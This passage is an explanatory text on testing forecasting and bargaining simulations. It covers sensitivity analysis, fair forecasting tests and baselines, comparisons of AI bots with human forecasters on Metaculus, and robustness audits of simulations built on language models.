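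Changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only when inputs change together. Raising the United Kingdom's salience to 92 leaves the median at 7, and so does lowering Greece's from 70 to 67. Making both changes moves the median to 10.

### Running many draws

An analyst can vary all the uncertain inputs together as follows:

1. Ask the experts for a range for each input.
2. Draw a value at random from every range. If one expert may have overrated a whole group of actors, raise or lower that group's scores together.
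3. Run the entire simulation with those values, using a new random seed if the program involves chance.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and record every forecast.
5. Report how the forecasts are distributed and which inputs made the difference.

For the car data, suppose each salience could lie anywhere within ten points of its recorded value, up to 100. The weighted median is then 7 years in about 55 percent of random draws and 10 years in about 45 percent. The analyst should report both numbers with their shares, since no draw produces the average across draws, 8.4. The weighted mean falls between 7.2 and 7.6 in 95 percent of draws. The saliences of the four largest countries account for about four-fifths of the variation in the balance between the governments at 10 and all the others, so further interviews should focus on those four.

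The governments settled on 8.83 years, far outside the mean's range. Like the intervals for Paris, that range leaves out error in the model itself, and here it also leaves out errors in positions. More draws would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't account for these errors. The model's record gives a better idea of its total error. On the 162 European Union issues, the weighted mean missed by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale, which is equivalent to 1.4 of the six years between the opening positions. An honest forecast would therefore have been about 7.4 years, with a typical error of 1.4 years. The mean missed the car deadline by 1.44 years.

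### A fair forecasting test

A forecaster should publish every forecast before the event, with its date and exact wording, and keep the failures on the list. The exact wording can also help the forecaster by showing that a forecast was more specific than a press summary suggests. The *Science News* account of the 1984 forecast on Iran names Khamenei and Rafsanjani as future leaders without ranking them. The original article, as Scholz and colleagues quote it, calls the contest between the two close but adds that "the advantage seems to lie with Khamenei", who got the higher office.

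The forecaster also needs to fix the issue scale in advance. Afterwards, at least two people who have not seen the forecasts should score the outcome separately. If they disagree, the report should give the ranking of methods under each score, because a ten-point difference on one issue was enough to change the ranking of the Paris forecasts.

Most studies cover too few issues to show which of two methods predicts more accurately. If one method's predictions are truly closer to the outcome on two-thirds of issues, a researcher needs about 70 independent issues for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If they are closer on 60 percent, the researcher needs about 200.

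Issues from the same negotiation count for less, because one event can affect them all. With *m* issues per negotiation and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, *n* issues are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If the correlation is 0.2, thirty issues from three conferences are worth about 11, while thirty issues from ten conferences are worth about 21. Small samples from many negotiations are therefore more useful than a thorough study of a few.

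A test also needs baselines, since an average error of 18 points means little by itself. Each baseline answers a different question.

| Baseline | Information it uses | What a better score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the scale | None | The forecasts contain information about the case |
| No change | Existing policy | The method can tell when policy will move |
| Weighted mean of opening positions | The simulation's own inputs | The simulated bargaining improves accuracy |
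| Average of experts' forecasts | The experts' judgement | The whole procedure is better than asking the experts |

The weighted mean is the most important baseline for defending a simulation's rules. If a program predicts outcomes better than the midpoint but no better than the weighted mean, its inputs are good but its rules are unnecessary.

A recent dispute about another forecasting contest shows how much the choice of baseline matters. ForecastBench, a test of human and AI forecasters, includes questions from prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Matching them is impressive, but *The copier line* uses a different baseline, the market price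 that forecasters were shown. It finds that 442 of all 527 forecasters would have scored better on these questions by copying that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. If a simulation's experts also state their own forecasts, its output can be tested against those forecasts in the same way.

### People and AI as a yardstick

By 2026, simulations also had competition from general-purpose AI forecasters. The best evidence on their accuracy comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that compares AI programs ("bots") with a team of ten experienced human forecasters ("Pros"). In spring 2026, the Pros and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, and chose the ten bots using a separate set of questions.

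*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the Pros for each season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
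| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935), and four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that by September an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

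In spring 2026 the Pros scored higher on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal. A sign test like the one in the Paris study would have found the Pros significantly better. Because the choice of scoring rule can decide the result of a forecasting test, researchers should announce it before they see the outcomes.

Averaging in more forecasters helps only if they are reasonably good. In the summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, but all 274 bots together scored −12.08. This is another reason to test experts before combining their judgements.

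A forecasting bot costs little to run and can serve as a baseline. Metaculus runs its own bots with a standard prompt and a summary of recent news. The prompt includes a question about what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and a reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time". A team testing a bargaining simulation could give a bot the same issue scales on the day it publishes its forecasts, and have the bot assign a probability to each part of the scale. If the test measures mean absolute error, the median of that distribution is the appropriate single forecast.

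A useful test is to run the bot with and without the experts' table of positions, salience and capability. If the table makes the bot more accurate, the experts' numbers contain useful information. If the bot with the table also beats the simulation, the simulation is making poor use of those numbers.

Metaculus questions differ from those in the bargaining studies, so a bot that matches the Pros on Metaculus might not have predicted, for example, the terms of the Paris Agreement well. But a simulation is hard to justify as a forecasting tool if it can't beat a bot on the questions the simulation is meant to answer.

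### Three uses of the output

Some users only want to know how a dispute will end. For them, the right evidence is that the simulation accurately predicted the outcomes of similar disputes in a fair test, and it matters little whether the simulated threats and trades resemble real ones.

A lobbyist or diplomat wants to know which actor's change of position would affect the outcome most. A good forecasting record does not show that a model can identify that actor. On the car data, the weighted median and the weighted mean give similar forecasts but lead to very different advice about whom to persuade.

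| Change in position | Weighted median | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7.39 |
| Germany from 4 to 5 | 7 | 7.58 |
| United Kingdom from 10 to 9 | 7 | 7.18 |
| Ireland from 7 to 8 | 8 | 7.40 |

If the median position predicts the outcome, a car maker seeking a longer delay should ignore Germany and persuade Ireland, which has less than one percent of the effective power, but if the mean predicts it, persuading Ireland would achieve almost nothing. Even if both rules had forecast a hundred past disputes equally well, the car maker could not use that record to choose between them, because it covers only what happened and not what would have happened if Ireland had changed its position.

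*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes the same gap in AI forecasting. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because one event can predict another without causing it. For example, Chinese energy reforms may usually pass when the president supports them, but he may support them because the ministries have already agreed to them.

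The Institute's researchers are studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing, play on and observe the effect directly. Researchers can run the same experiment in a bargaining simulation, but they learn only what the change does inside the simulation.

Better evidence comes from real negotiations in which an actor changed position for reasons outside the negotiation. In March 2004, for example, Spain elected a new government while the European Union was deadlocked over voting rules in a draft constitution. The new government was more flexible, and the members reached agreement in June. A modeller who had published a prediction of how far a change in Spain's position would shift the outcome could have tested it against that agreement. One case would still be weak evidence, because Poland softened its position too. At a minimum,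 the ranking of influential actors should hold under reasonable changes to the inputs and rules.

The third use is to organise disagreements among analysts. Suppose two analysts disagree about whether Germany's position is 4 or 6 years and whether the United Kingdom's salience is 90 or 94. If they use the weighted median, only the disagreement about the United Kingdom affects the forecast, which is 7 years if the salience is 90 and 10 years if it is 94. If they use the weighted mean, they should look for evidence about Germany instead, because its position changes the forecast by about four and a half months and the United Kingdom's salience changes it by only about nine days.

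Analysts can use a model to identify the sources of their disagreements even if it has no record of accurate forecasts, but they must agree that it represents the dispute fairly. Otherwise they may focus on an argument that matters only in the program. A sensible trial would give two groups of analysts the same files and let only one group use the model. Outside judges could then assess which group identified the sources of its disagreements more clearly and whether that group then collected more useful evidence.

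### Simulations built on language models

Language models make all of these checks harder, because nobody can inspect the rule that turns an actor's description into a decision. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to imitate human behaviour. They checked whether each study used a test that matched its purpose, compared its results with human data or with experimental benchmarks fixed in advance, and got results that held up over repeated runs. Many studies relied instead on whether the behaviour looked believable, or on measures only loosely connected to the process they were meant to explain. One person classified all the studies, so some of the judgements may be debatable.

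The preprint *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) counts the studies that used each main method of validation. Fourteen compared their results with well-known social patterns, 12 used human or AI judges, and 12 used human data; some used more than one method. Only one relied mainly on internal consistency, the category that includes sensitivity tests.

Matching a well-known pattern is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate. One study reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike of a comment influences later readers, but its agents followed the herd more than people do, so the simulation would overstate the size of the effect. The agents may also be reproducing a pattern described in their training data, which includes scientific literature. The same problem affects WarAgent, a simulation of countries in historical wars. The WarAgent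 paper compares the simulated alliances and declarations of war with the real ones, but a language model trained on accounts of those wars can get these right without simulating any diplomacy. Changing the countries' names and some details of the setting would help to show how much of the result comes from memorized history.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much superficial choices affect a simulation's results. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers told the agents to be strategic and maximise their own points, and wrote this instruction as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. With 30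 runs per version, changing only the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change moved another leading model's rate by one point.

A bargaining simulation needs the same kind of audit. The modeller can write each party's capability as a sentence and then as a table, list the parties in a different order, and replace one language model with another. None of these changes alters the dispute, so the agreement should stay roughly the same. Repeating one version many times will not show whether the agreement depends on these choices, and may make the result look more certain than it is. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) notes concerns that language models vary too little in their behaviour. If they do, repeated runs will differ less than real negotiations would.

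Ye and colleagues ask for stronger audits as the claims become more ambitious, from modest checks for a simulation that only suggests ideas, to more for one that explains why something happens, to the most for one that recommends a policy. They also warn that the overall result can be stable even when the process behind it is not. In a simulated social network, for example, similar clusters of like-minded users may form in every run while many individual agents end up in different clusters. Simulated parties could likewise reach the same agreement in every run through different coalitions, so anyone using the simulation to choose negotiating partners should compare the coalitions across runs as well as the agreements.
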